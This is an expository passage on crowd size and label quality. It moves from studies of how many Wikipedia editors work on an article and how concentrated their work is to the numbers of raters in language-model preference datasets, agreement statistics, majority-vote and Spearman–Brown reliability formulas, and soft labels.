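Kittur and Kraut are cautious about claiming causation, because even a study that follows articles over time can't rule out everything that might affect both the editing and the quality.

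An editor's dedication can affect both how concentrated the edits are and how good the article is. If a hundred passers-by each make one edit, the Gini coefficient is zero and nobody looks after the article. If one enthusiast then makes 200 edits to prepare it for Featured status, both the Gini coefficient and the grade will probably rise. The article may have improved because the enthusiast worked hard, not because a core of editors made it easier for everyone else to coordinate. Asking a hundred casual editors to let one of them do most of the work would not necessarily have the same effect.

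### Which parts of an article suffer

The need to coordinate should do the most harm to work that depends on other people's work. Correcting a date requires little knowledge of the rest of the article, while reorganising its sections requires reading all of it. Kittur, Lee and Kraut, in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* (2009), tested whether extra editors help with tasks like correcting a date and hurt tasks like reorganising an article. They place Wikipedia between the extremes of rating films on Netflix, which each person can do independently, and changing the Linux kernel, where a change may affect many other components.

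The researchers began with 20 articles about American rock singers and compared coverage, which editors can extend one fact at a time, with readability, which requires a consistent style and structure. A computer scored coverage by adding up words, links, references and similar features, and human coders checked each article for ten kinds of information. Two coders rated readability.

Articles with more editors had significantly better coverage on the computer's measure, but not on the human one. Their readability was slightly worse, with a coefficient of −0.276 for each doubling of editors and a standard error of 0.137, which just misses the usual threshold for significance with so few articles. The harm was smaller when editing was more concentrated, and according to the fitted coefficients, it disappeared once the Gini coefficient passed about 0.47, compared with an average of 0.37.

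Twenty articles are very few for a model with three predictors. Kittur and colleagues acknowledge that the coders, who were neither music experts nor professional writers, had trouble spotting missing information and subtle problems with the prose.

For a larger test, they collected 4,601 suggestions for improvement from experienced Wikipedians' reviews of 230 articles. They sorted these into problems that an editor could fix independently, such as missing facts or citations, and interdependent ones, such as bias or poor organisation. Each doubling of the number of editors went with an increase of 1.6 percentage points in the interdependent share. Four doublings, from 16 editors to 256, would therefore raise the share by about six percentage points. The increase was smaller when a few editors did more of the work, and disappeared when the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the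 work was divided, was about 0.13 above average.

The share of interdependent problems can rise even when an article improves. Suppose reviewers find ten missing citations and five style problems. If new editors then supply five of the citations and leave the style alone, the share of interdependent problems rises from a third to a half. Kittur and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish this from a real increase in interdependent problems.

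The sorting of problems is also debatable. Almost half of the problems they counted as interdependent concerned conventions, and their example is dates in the wrong format. Dates should be consistent throughout an article, but one person can correct them all in a few minutes without consulting anyone.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that extra editors help more with some tasks than with others. The evidence that extra editors make the interdependent parts worse is weaker, because it comes mainly from the readability of 20 articles about singers.

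### Who the editors are

Robert and Romero asked a related question about their 4,317 film articles: does the value of a larger crowd depend on who is in it? They measured five characteristics of each article's editors:

- how unequally they shared the work on the article
- how unequally experienced they were on the rest of Wikipedia
- how varied their interests were, judged by how little their other articles overlapped
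- how many edits they had made elsewhere on average
- how likely they were to come back and edit the article again in a later month

The outcome was the article's grade on their four-point scale. For an article with average editors, an increase of one standard deviation in crowd size, or about 3.4 times as many people, predicted a gain of 0.335 grades. Each characteristic raised or lowered this figure:

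| One standard deviation more of | Change in the benefit of a larger crowd |
|---|---|
| Unequal work on the article | +0.163 |
| Variety of interests | +0.080 |
| Experience | +0.062 |
| Unequal experience across Wikipedia | +0.029 |
| Returning editors | −0.076 |

If all five characteristics are one standard deviation on the favourable side, the benefit is 0.745 grades, more than twice the average. If all five are on the unfavourable side, the benefit is −0.075, so a larger crowd predicts a slightly lower grade.

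Inequality of work matters most, as it did for Kittur and Kraut. If the other characteristics are average, the benefit of a larger crowd falls to zero at a Gini coefficient of about 0.23. Kittur and Kraut's formula changes sign at a similar value, 0.25, even though they studied changes in quality across many subjects and Robert and Romero compared film articles with one another. Neither figure is a reliable threshold, because both depend on the assumption that the effect changes linearly. The film articles had an average Gini coefficient of 0.53, and few were near 0.23.

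Gini coefficients also depend on what researchers count. Reeves and colleagues report a value of about 0.8 for the English Wikipedia, measured across everyone who edited the site in a given month. An editor who makes thousands of edits a month may spread them over thousands of articles and dominate none, so the site-wide figure doesn't show that a typical article has a strong core.

The result for variety of interests is limited because nearly all the crowds studied were very diverse. Two editors of the same film article shared, on average, only 0.6% of all the articles that either had worked on. Even at one standard deviation less variety, the overlap is only about 1.5%. The study therefore can't show what would happen in a group of people with the same interests.

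Robert and Romero suggest that turnover helps large crowds because people who fit in badly leave and their disputes end. Low retention could also be a result of quality instead of a cause, since editors may have little reason to return to a polished article.

Adding all five interactions raised the share of variation in grades that the model explains from 23% to 26%. The model therefore leaves most of the difference in quality between film articles unexplained, and Robert and Romero describe the effects as not very large.

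### Why there is no single best number

A small core is not an advantage everywhere. In *The impact of initial group characteristics on quality in online communities*, Rezgui, Jullien and Crowston (2019) studied 1,448 articles on the Arabic, Romanian and Thai Wikipedias. For each article they identified the core group of its first two years, meaning the most active editors who together made at least a third of the edits. They then compared Good and Featured articles with B-class and C-class articles.

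Each additional core editor multiplied the odds of a high grade by about 1.25. Articles with five or fewer core editors usually had low grades, and those with 15 or more usually had high ones. In between, the grade depended on the editors' experience and how much they differed from one another. The share of high-quality articles levelled off at around 40 core editors and showed no sign of falling, although few articles had a core that large.

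This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few people should do most of the work. A core group is larger when more people are active, but also when they share the work more evenly, because it then takes more of them to make a third of the edits. Popular subjects may explain part of the result, because they attract many editors at the start and keep getting attention for years. The problem on the smaller Wikipedias may also be too few committed editors, rather than too many as on the English one.

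These 40 people are also not comparable to the 22 editors that Yasseri and Kertész suggested as an optimum. Rezgui and colleagues counted only the most active editors in an article's first two years, while Yasseri and Kertész counted everyone who had ever edited it. An article with a core of 40 might have hundreds of editors in all.

Ren, Zhang and Kraut (2023), in *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?*, reviewed 217 papers about how Wikipedia's editors work together. In their framework, borrowed from research on ordinary teams, a group's size affects its results through factors such as coordination, leadership and conflict. Two Wikipedia articles with fifty editors each can differ in all three, so there is no single best number of editors for both. One may need another fifty people to fill in missing facts, while the other needs one person to reorganise what is already there.

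## How many raters existing preference datasets use, and why raters disagree

A comparison in a preference dataset usually has one to five raters, while a Wikipedia article may have hundreds of editors. Whether a comparison needs more raters depends on why they disagree, because another rater may catch a mistake but can't prove whose taste is better.

### How many raters the datasets have

OpenAI set an early pattern with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. This made labels cheap, but all the labels from one ranking depend on one person's judgment. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. The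 team also kept the group small so that it could communicate closely with raters who did the job full-time. Teaching them all the same standard was a kind of coordination work, although the raters never had to fit their choices together.

Anthropic also relied on a small group for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The batches described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) add up to about 162,000 comparisons, and roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. The size of the whole pool is unclear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* puts it at 115, but a table in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* lists 115 as the number of people who answered demographic questions for a different study. The table's figure for HH-RLHF is 28, which covers only the main contributors.

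Later projects often paid for several raters per comparison. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA used about 1,000 American annotators, up from 200 for the previous version, and assigned up to five to each sample. They scored two responses separately and also chose between them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released the choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extended the series to more tasks and languages.

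*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref has four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, from a pool of 227 people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated how well these raters agreed.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a varying number of raters per comparison. The raters compared messages that AI agents had written for a user and that might reveal private details. When the first raters produced no clear majority, the researchers added more. Training comparisons had 2.47 raters on average, and test comparisons had 3.35.

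| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Rater pool | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6 to 36 for each of 33,000 prompts | Mostly 1 | About 40 | 72.6% |
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 | 1 | Unclear; about 20 people did most of the work | 63%, with researchers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 after filtering | 3 to 5 | About 1,000 | κ = 0.489 before filtering |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 227 | κ = 0.268 |
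| Skywork-Reward-V2, human labels | Roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels | Not stated | Fewer than 20 | 76% to 81%, with earlier labels |
| PrivacyAlign | 1,350 | 2 to 6 in training, 3 to 5 in testing | 599 | 78.1% (κ = 0.606) |

The number of Skywork labels is an estimate. The annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

### What the agreement rates measure

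The last column of the table mixes several measures. Anthropic compared its crowdworkers with its own researchers instead of with each other. Skywork's original annotators could use AI tools. The team had people relabel comparisons without these tools, and the new labels matched the original human labels for 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones.

Percentages also look better than they are. Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

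κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much people agree beyond chance. It is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.45. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, reports that the researchers agreed with hired labellers on only 46% of summaries. Guessing would have given 25%, because there were four options to choose from.

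Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Tamber and colleagues also asked raters whether each message left out something the task required. Raters gave the same answer 75.8% of the time, almost as often as they agreed about which message was better. However, they answered yes for only 16.5% of messages. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, so the κ for this question is 0.12.

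The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref figures use a version of κ that penalises large disagreements, such as "much better" against "much worse", more than small ones, so they are not directly comparable with the PrivacyAlign figure.

Filtering can raise agreement without any rater becoming more reliable. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar of the three to five labels on each comparison, then removed the 10% of comparisons on which even those three were far apart. This raised κ from 0.489 to 0.843. Also removing comparisons on which the average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. They take the first increase as evidence that removing outlying labels is an effective way to improve agreement. But if five people chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would choose the same response, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement every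 time. The effect is weaker on their six-point scale but works in the same direction, so the original 0.489 is the best measure of how much their raters agreed.

Other projects removed difficult comparisons less visibly. Anthropic excluded comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, and Skywork's annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide. Tamber and colleagues used only pairs for which at least two of three AI judges agreed on a winner. Their raters could also revise a choice after reading an AI-written summary of how the two messages differed. These may be sensible ways to build a dataset, but they make people seem to agree more than they do.

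### Slips and close calls

A slip is a mistake that the rater would correct on a second look, such as overlooking a false statement. In a close call, the two responses are about equally good and the same rater could choose either. Raters can also disagree because their tastes or values differ, even if each reads carefully and finds the choice easy. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a similar distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn. Slips and close calls are largely random, while differences in values are systematic.

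*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found clear rater mistakes in HH-RLHF. The study scored the dataset's comparisons with eight reward models, and in 7% of comparisons all eight gave the higher score to the response that the original rater had rejected. In one of these, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a response that suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs. Three new annotators also labelled samples from the dataset. When at least two of them and all eight models disagreed with the original label, that label was plainly a mistake in 64% of cases.

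However, mistakes explained only 2% of the disagreements among the three new annotators. The share is probably higher in ordinary paid work, because these annotators had to explain every label, which gave them time to notice errors.

The same raters disagree more often when the options are closer in quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a person's summary and a weak model's. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same model. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of that increase may have come from noticing mistakes and some from persuading each other.

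Asking the same person twice is a more direct way to separate mistakes and close calls from differences in values, because few people change their values within a few days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to the participant's personal details and the other without. Three days later, the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

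| First judgment | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If slight preferences are close calls, strong ones should be more stable, and they were. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17, even treating all 75 judgments as independent). Some of the changes may also have been switches to "about the same" rather than reversals.

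The overall figure of 68% is more informative because it is lower than the agreement between different people in InstructGPT or PrivacyAlign. If each judgment matched a person's settled preference 80% of the time, two judgments would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whether they came from one person or from two people with identical preferences. An agreement rate of around 70% therefore doesn't prove that raters have different values. The tasks differ too much to apply the 68% to other datasets, but any project could measure its own rate by giving each rater a few comparisons twice.

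### Different tastes and values

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of taste in comparisons on which raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per comparison:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
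|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than mistakes by raters. This is weaker evidence for stable differences between people than it sounds, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. Two responses may differ in length even when a rater finds them about equally good, and that rater might choose differently on another day. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (κ just under 0.6).

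Their evidence from strong preferences is more convincing. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Responses of similar quality should rarely produce such conflicts, although rating mistakes could explain some of them.

Yeh and colleagues asked their annotators for reasons. Of the cases where the three disagreed, 37% came from different thresholds, meaning they looked for the same quality but differed on how much was enough. Another 29% came from different criteria, and 28% from questions with no objective answer, such as where to go on holiday. The sample was small, with 160 comparisons in all.

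Raters can also agree about each quality of a response and still disagree about the winner. If two raters both think response A is more helpful and response B is safer, but one cares more about helpfulness and the other about safety, they will choose different responses. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they picked a single overall winner, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Separate questions make the labels more consistent, but the developer then has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. With a single question, the raters do this weighing themselves, and the dataset doesn't record how.

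### What more raters per comparison cannot fix

The label depends on whom the project hired if raters disagree because their values differ. But if they disagree only because they make mistakes or the responses are close in quality, any careful person can replace any other, and a second judgment from the same rater would be almost as useful as one from someone new.

Suppose 40% of an assistant's users prefer long answers, but 80% of the people in the rater pool do. If one rater compares a long answer with a short one, there is an 80% chance that the long one is labeled as better. With five raters and a majority vote the chance is 94%, and with 25 it is over 99.9%. Adding raters measures the pool's preference more reliably, but most users still want the short answer. Recording the share of votes instead of the winner doesn't solve the problem, because the share for the long answer will settle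 near the pool's 80% instead of the users' 40%.

The InstructGPT team says its raters, mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, clearly don't represent everyone who will use the models. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 14 were under 35. The team also chose raters partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, so it selected people who shared the researchers' views as well as people who worked carefully.

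Any project that removes raters for disagreeing with others, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, runs the same risk. Having raters repeat some judgments would help distinguish careless raters from careful ones with unusual tastes, because only the careless raters would contradict their own earlier choices.

Even a randomly chosen pool of users can be too small. If 40% of users prefer long answers, the share in a pool of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and in a pool of 1,500 by about 1.3. Having each of the 20 people label a thousand comparisons instead of ten would not reduce the 11-point error.

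### Datasets with many distinct people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* has labels from far more people than the early projects did. It contains 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and the median participant made only 19. About 13% of participants were between 55 and 64, an age group with no one among HH-RLHF's 28 main contributors. But a large pool can still be unrepresentative. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% of PRISM's participants were white and more than 40% came from the United States and Britain. And because no two people judged the same responses, PRISM's labels alone can't show whether a difference between two participants comes from their values or from the responses they read.

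*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta's researchers. Its 3,603 raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They made 233,319 choices, each among four responses, and two thirds of these choices were in languages other than English. At least ten raters judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides. The median rater made 67 choices, which helps researchers learn individual tastes. Agarwal and colleagues consider the dataset's coverage of non-Western countries too narrow.

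The Meta team also found that a diverse pool of raters isn't enough if the responses are all alike. Some grieving users, for instance, would like an answer that draws on their faith, but raters can't choose one if every response is secular. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of the people. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned towards tradition, or none put security ahead of self-expression.

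For Community Alignment, the team asked a model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. To test this method, they used it to generate new responses to PRISM's prompts, had an AI judge label them according to a chosen value, and trained models on the labels. The trained models beat the models they started from on that value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. With PRISM's original responses, the win rate was close to chance.

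Agarwal and colleagues built a preference dataset without recruiting raters. They took 100 respondents in each of 20 countries from nationally representative surveys, and had language models turn each person's answers about values into comparisons with a preferred response. This produced about 500,000 comparisons from 2,000 people. The generated preferences kept much of the difference between countries. In a test on five countries, a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from them 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% by guessing. But the respondents never saw the responses being compared, so each label is a model's guess about what a person would have chosen.

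### Keeping the split instead of choosing a winner

A project that finds a real division of opinion can record it as a soft label, the share of raters who chose each response. A single reward model can't fully represent the division because it gives each response one score, so it always ranks the same one higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several reward models, with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every comparison, the total weight of the models that prefer response A equals the share of people who prefer it.

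For example, a set might contain three reward models with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If 70% of people prefer A in one comparison, the set is calibrated on that comparison when the 0.4 model and one of the 0.3 models score A higher. If people split 60–40 in another comparison, the two 0.3 models should favor the majority's choice and the 0.4 model the minority's. Each reward model ranks responses consistently, and developers can train a separate language model on each. A product could then show users several answers, let them pick the model that suits them, or choose a model at random according to the weights.

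A small set of reward models is enough to approximate a population's preferences well. If we choose k people at random and build a reward model that copies each one, the share of models that prefer A estimates the share p of the population that does, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the average squared error is at most 0.01, or about ten percentage points on a typical comparison, however large the population is.

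In practice, nobody knows any rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Their method adds one reward model at a time, each trained to reduce the remaining error. In their experiments, these sets matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always picks the same winner could.

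The method doesn't require data on who gave which label or what group they belong to. This protects raters' privacy and avoids assuming that people of the same age or nationality think alike. But many different mixtures of people can produce the same splits, so the reward models may not correspond to real groups. The splits also reflect the rater pool, which may differ from the users. If 80% of the pool prefers long answers, a calibrated set will give 80% of its weight to models that score long answers higher, even if only 40% of users prefer them.

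## What each added rater does to one label

The best number of raters for each comparison depends on how often a single rater is right and on whether the project wants to record a winner, an average score or the share of votes for each response.

### How a majority vote improves

Label accuracy, q, is the probability that one rater's label is correct. Suppose that q is above one half and is the same for every rater and every comparison, and that raters make mistakes independently.

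With three raters, the majority label is correct if all of them are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so the probability of exactly two right labels is 3q²(1 − q). The total is:

M_3(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

For a larger odd number of raters, m, we add up the probabilities of every outcome with more right labels than wrong ones:

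M_m(q) = the sum of C(m, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(m − j), for j from (m + 1)/2 to m

Here j is the number of raters who are right, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from m.

| Accuracy of one rater (q) | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 7 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.929 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

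When each rater is right 75% of the time (q = 0.75), going from one rater to three adds 9.4 percentage points to the label's accuracy, going from three to five adds 5.3, and going from five to seven adds 3.3. Raters who are right 90% of the time leave few errors for a larger group to correct. When raters are right only 60% of the time, there are many more errors to correct, but accuracy rises slowly as raters are added, and even 25 of them reach only 85%.

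The curve never turns down. Two new raters can change the result of an odd-sized vote only if it was decided by a single vote and they both vote against the winner. They rescue a wrong majority if both are right, and they spoil a correct one if both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of spoiling from the probability of rescuing gives the gain from adding two raters to a group of m:

gain = C(m, (m + 1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((m + 1)/2) × (2q − 1)

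Every factor is positive when q is between one half and 1, so the gain is always positive and there is no peak. Returns diminish because each gain is less than 4q(1 − q) times the one before, or less than three quarters of it when q is 0.75.

This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concludes that a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that a huge group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) defends versions of the first conclusion but calls the second untenable, because real voters share evidence and other influences that can mislead them all at once.

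The theorem requires an odd number of voters because, if a coin toss settles ties, four raters are exactly as accurate as three, and two are no more accurate than one. The fourth label on each MultiPref comparison therefore doesn't make the majority label more accurate, although it helps measure how raters' opinions divide.

Majority labels from the same number of raters also differ in reliability. If q is 0.75 and both responses are equally likely to be correct beforehand, a unanimous vote of three is right 96% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single label, because two of the votes cancel out. Such narrow majorities are common. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of the items, and only two agreed on 53%. On the other 8%, each gave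 a different label.

A project can save money by asking for a third label only when the first two differ, since a third rater can't overturn two who agree. With q at 0.75, the first two agree 62.5% of the time, so this rule gives the accuracy of three raters for an average of 2.375 labels. Tamber and colleagues used a similar rule for PrivacyAlign. The rule is less suitable for recording how divided raters are, because a comparison that stops after two matching labels looks unanimous even if a third rater would have disagreed.

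### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A project has to know q to use the table. Researchers who label photographs can check a sample against the right answers, but a preference typically has no "true label", as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

Projects can, however, measure the agreement rate, a, which is how often two raters give the same label to the same comparison. If all disagreement comes from mistakes, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

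a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Agreement rate | Estimated q | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 73% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 78% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

These rates are close to the ones for HH-RLHF, InstructGPT and PrivacyAlign. By this estimate, InstructGPT's single labels were wrong about one time in six, and two more raters per comparison would have cut the errors by more than half. (The HH-RLHF row also assumes that Anthropic's researchers were no more accurate than its crowdworkers, since its agreement rate compares the two groups.)

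The estimate is too optimistic if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose that raters are right 95% of the time on half of a dataset and 65% of the time on the other half:

| | q | Agreement rate | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Hard half | 0.65 | 54.5% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Whole dataset | 0.80 | 72.5% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Estimate from the overall agreement rate | 0.84 | 72.5% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

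The formula overstates both the accuracy of one rater and the benefit of adding more. With one rater, a fifth of the labels are wrong, nearly all of them in the hard half, where adding raters reduces errors slowly. With three raters, 14% of the labels are wrong instead of the predicted 7%.

Even if a project knew its raters' true average accuracy, putting that average into the majority formula would give too optimistic a result. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) explains that M_m(q) is a concave function of q above one half, meaning that it bends downward, so the average of its values is lower than its value at the average. In the paper's extreme case, every rater is right about some items and every rater is wrong about the rest, so majority voting changes nothing.

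In OpenAI's summarisation study, researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest, which suggests that preference data varies in this way. The formula converts those rates to accuracies of about 0.89 and 0.77. Estimating q separately for easy and hard comparisons reduces the problem, provided the project can tell them apart. Detecting varying difficulty from the labels requires four or more on at least some comparisons, because with three labels and two options, the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous votes whether or not difficulty varies.

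### When the raters disagree about values

An agreement rate of 73% could also come from raters who never make mistakes. If 84% of a pool always prefers long answers and 16% always prefers short ones, two random members agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. A majority of three will choose the long answer with probability 0.93, as the formula predicts, even though the raters who prefer short answers are not making errors.

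*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes an objective model, in which labels are noisy judgments of a right answer, from a subjective one, in which each label is valid. Condorcet's theorem was written for the objective case, but Dorner and Hardt apply the same arithmetic more widely by defining the correct label as the one most of the crowdworker population would choose. For preference data, q becomes the share of the population on the majority's side. Adding raters makes the label more likely to match the majority view, but if the population splits 55 to 45, the majority vote of even a hundred careful raters may not match it.

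Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that labels cannot show which interpretation of a disagreement is right if each rater must choose one of two responses and judges a comparison only once. They describe three populations that all produce a 50–50 vote. In the first, everybody chooses unpredictably. In the second, half the people firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. In the third, everybody considers the responses tied and picks one because the form requires it. A developer might want more labels in the first case, personalised models in the second and a different question in the third, but no amount of this data would show which case applied.

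Saravanan and Salla's team also shows how to identify ties and firm differences between raters. Offering a "no preference" option reveals the ties. Asking the same people again reveals firm differences, because the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person reverses their own earlier choice, depends only on how much stable preferences vary. If different raters disagree on 27% of comparisons and a typical rater reverses 20% of their own choices, stable differences account for the remaining seven percentage points. The method assumes that people judge afresh the second time, so raters who remember their first answers will seem to have firmer preferences than they do.

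### Average scores and vote shares

Some projects ask raters for a score, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and average the scores. Agreement between two raters is then a correlation, ρ, which is also the reliability of one rater's scores. The reliability of an average of k raters comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, published in 1910:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from treating each score as the item's real quality plus that rater's error. If the total variance of the scores is 1, ρ of it comes from real differences between items and 1 − ρ from errors. Averaging k independent raters divides the error variance by k but doesn't change the variance from real differences. Reliability is the share of the remaining variance that comes from real differences, ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

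For a soft label, the share of raters who chose a response, the relevant quantity is the standard error, or the typical distance between the share in the sample and the share p in the population:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/k)

The table assumes a fairly low ρ of 0.3 for the scores and, for the soft labels, a population in which 70% prefer response A.

| Raters | Reliability of an average score | Standard error of a soft label |
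|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Neither measure gets worse with more raters, but soft labels improve slowly because halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. Three raters can produce only four different shares, and if 70% of people prefer A, the three will be unanimous 37% of the time. A project that trains on those labels would treat many divided opinions as settled. Even with 21 raters, a true share of 70% is only two standard errors from an even split.

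Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Judging with Confidence*, when they trained AI judges to predict how opinion divides rather than which response wins. They argue that a judge should distinguish a 50–50 split from an 80–20 one. Most existing datasets had too few raters per comparison to give reliable shares, so they had a language model play randomly chosen characters and cast ten votes per comparison. Ten votes still leave a standard error of up to 0.16, and they measure how the language model simulates human disagreement rather than how people actually disagree.

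Averaging improves some kinds of score more than others. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports the reliability of expert and crowd raters on four qualities of text. For consistency, one expert's scores had a reliability of 0.90 and one crowdworker's had 0.50. Five crowdworkers together reached only 0.83, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, matching the expert would take about ten. For relevance, one crowdworker (0.48) was slightly more reliable than one expert (0.45).

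High reliability means that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores, but those scores could still be wrong. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the added raters are exchangeable with the existing ones, meaning equally reliable and equally correlated with everyone else.

The agreement figures that projects publish usually describe one rater, even if the dataset contains averages. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) calls the reliability of the whole group the correct unit for combined labels. For example, if we treat MultiPref's low κ of 0.268 as ρ, an average of four raters has a reliability of 0.59. Treating κ as ρ is roughly valid for the version of κ used there, but the result is only approximate because two of the four raters are experts and so aren't exchangeable with the others.

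### Where three to five labels came from

The usual justification for collecting three to five labels per item comes from two 2008 papers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, had recently made labels very cheap, and researchers wanted to know whether a few amateurs could replace an expert.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten labels per item on five language tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the scores of every possible group of one to ten workers, and counted how many workers it took to agree with a panel of experts as well as another expert did. The answer was four on average, but it varied widely:

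| What the workers scored | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|
| Anger, disgust or sadness | 2 |
| Positive or negative overall | 5 |
| Joy | 7 |
| Surprise | 9 |
| Fear | Ten were not enough |

A project that always used four raters per item would waste half its labels on anger and have too few for joy. Matching an expert was also a modest standard, because the experts' scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with each other. The crowd did very well on tasks with clearer answers. Ten workers deciding what "president" meant in 177 passages disagreed with the answer key only once, and in that case the key was wrong.

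Snow and colleagues paid $2 for all 7,000 headline scores. At that price, a project can easily afford ten labels per item. The Skywork team's cheapest preference pair cost $0.10, about 350 times as much as one of these scores, so ten labels per item would be much harder to justify.

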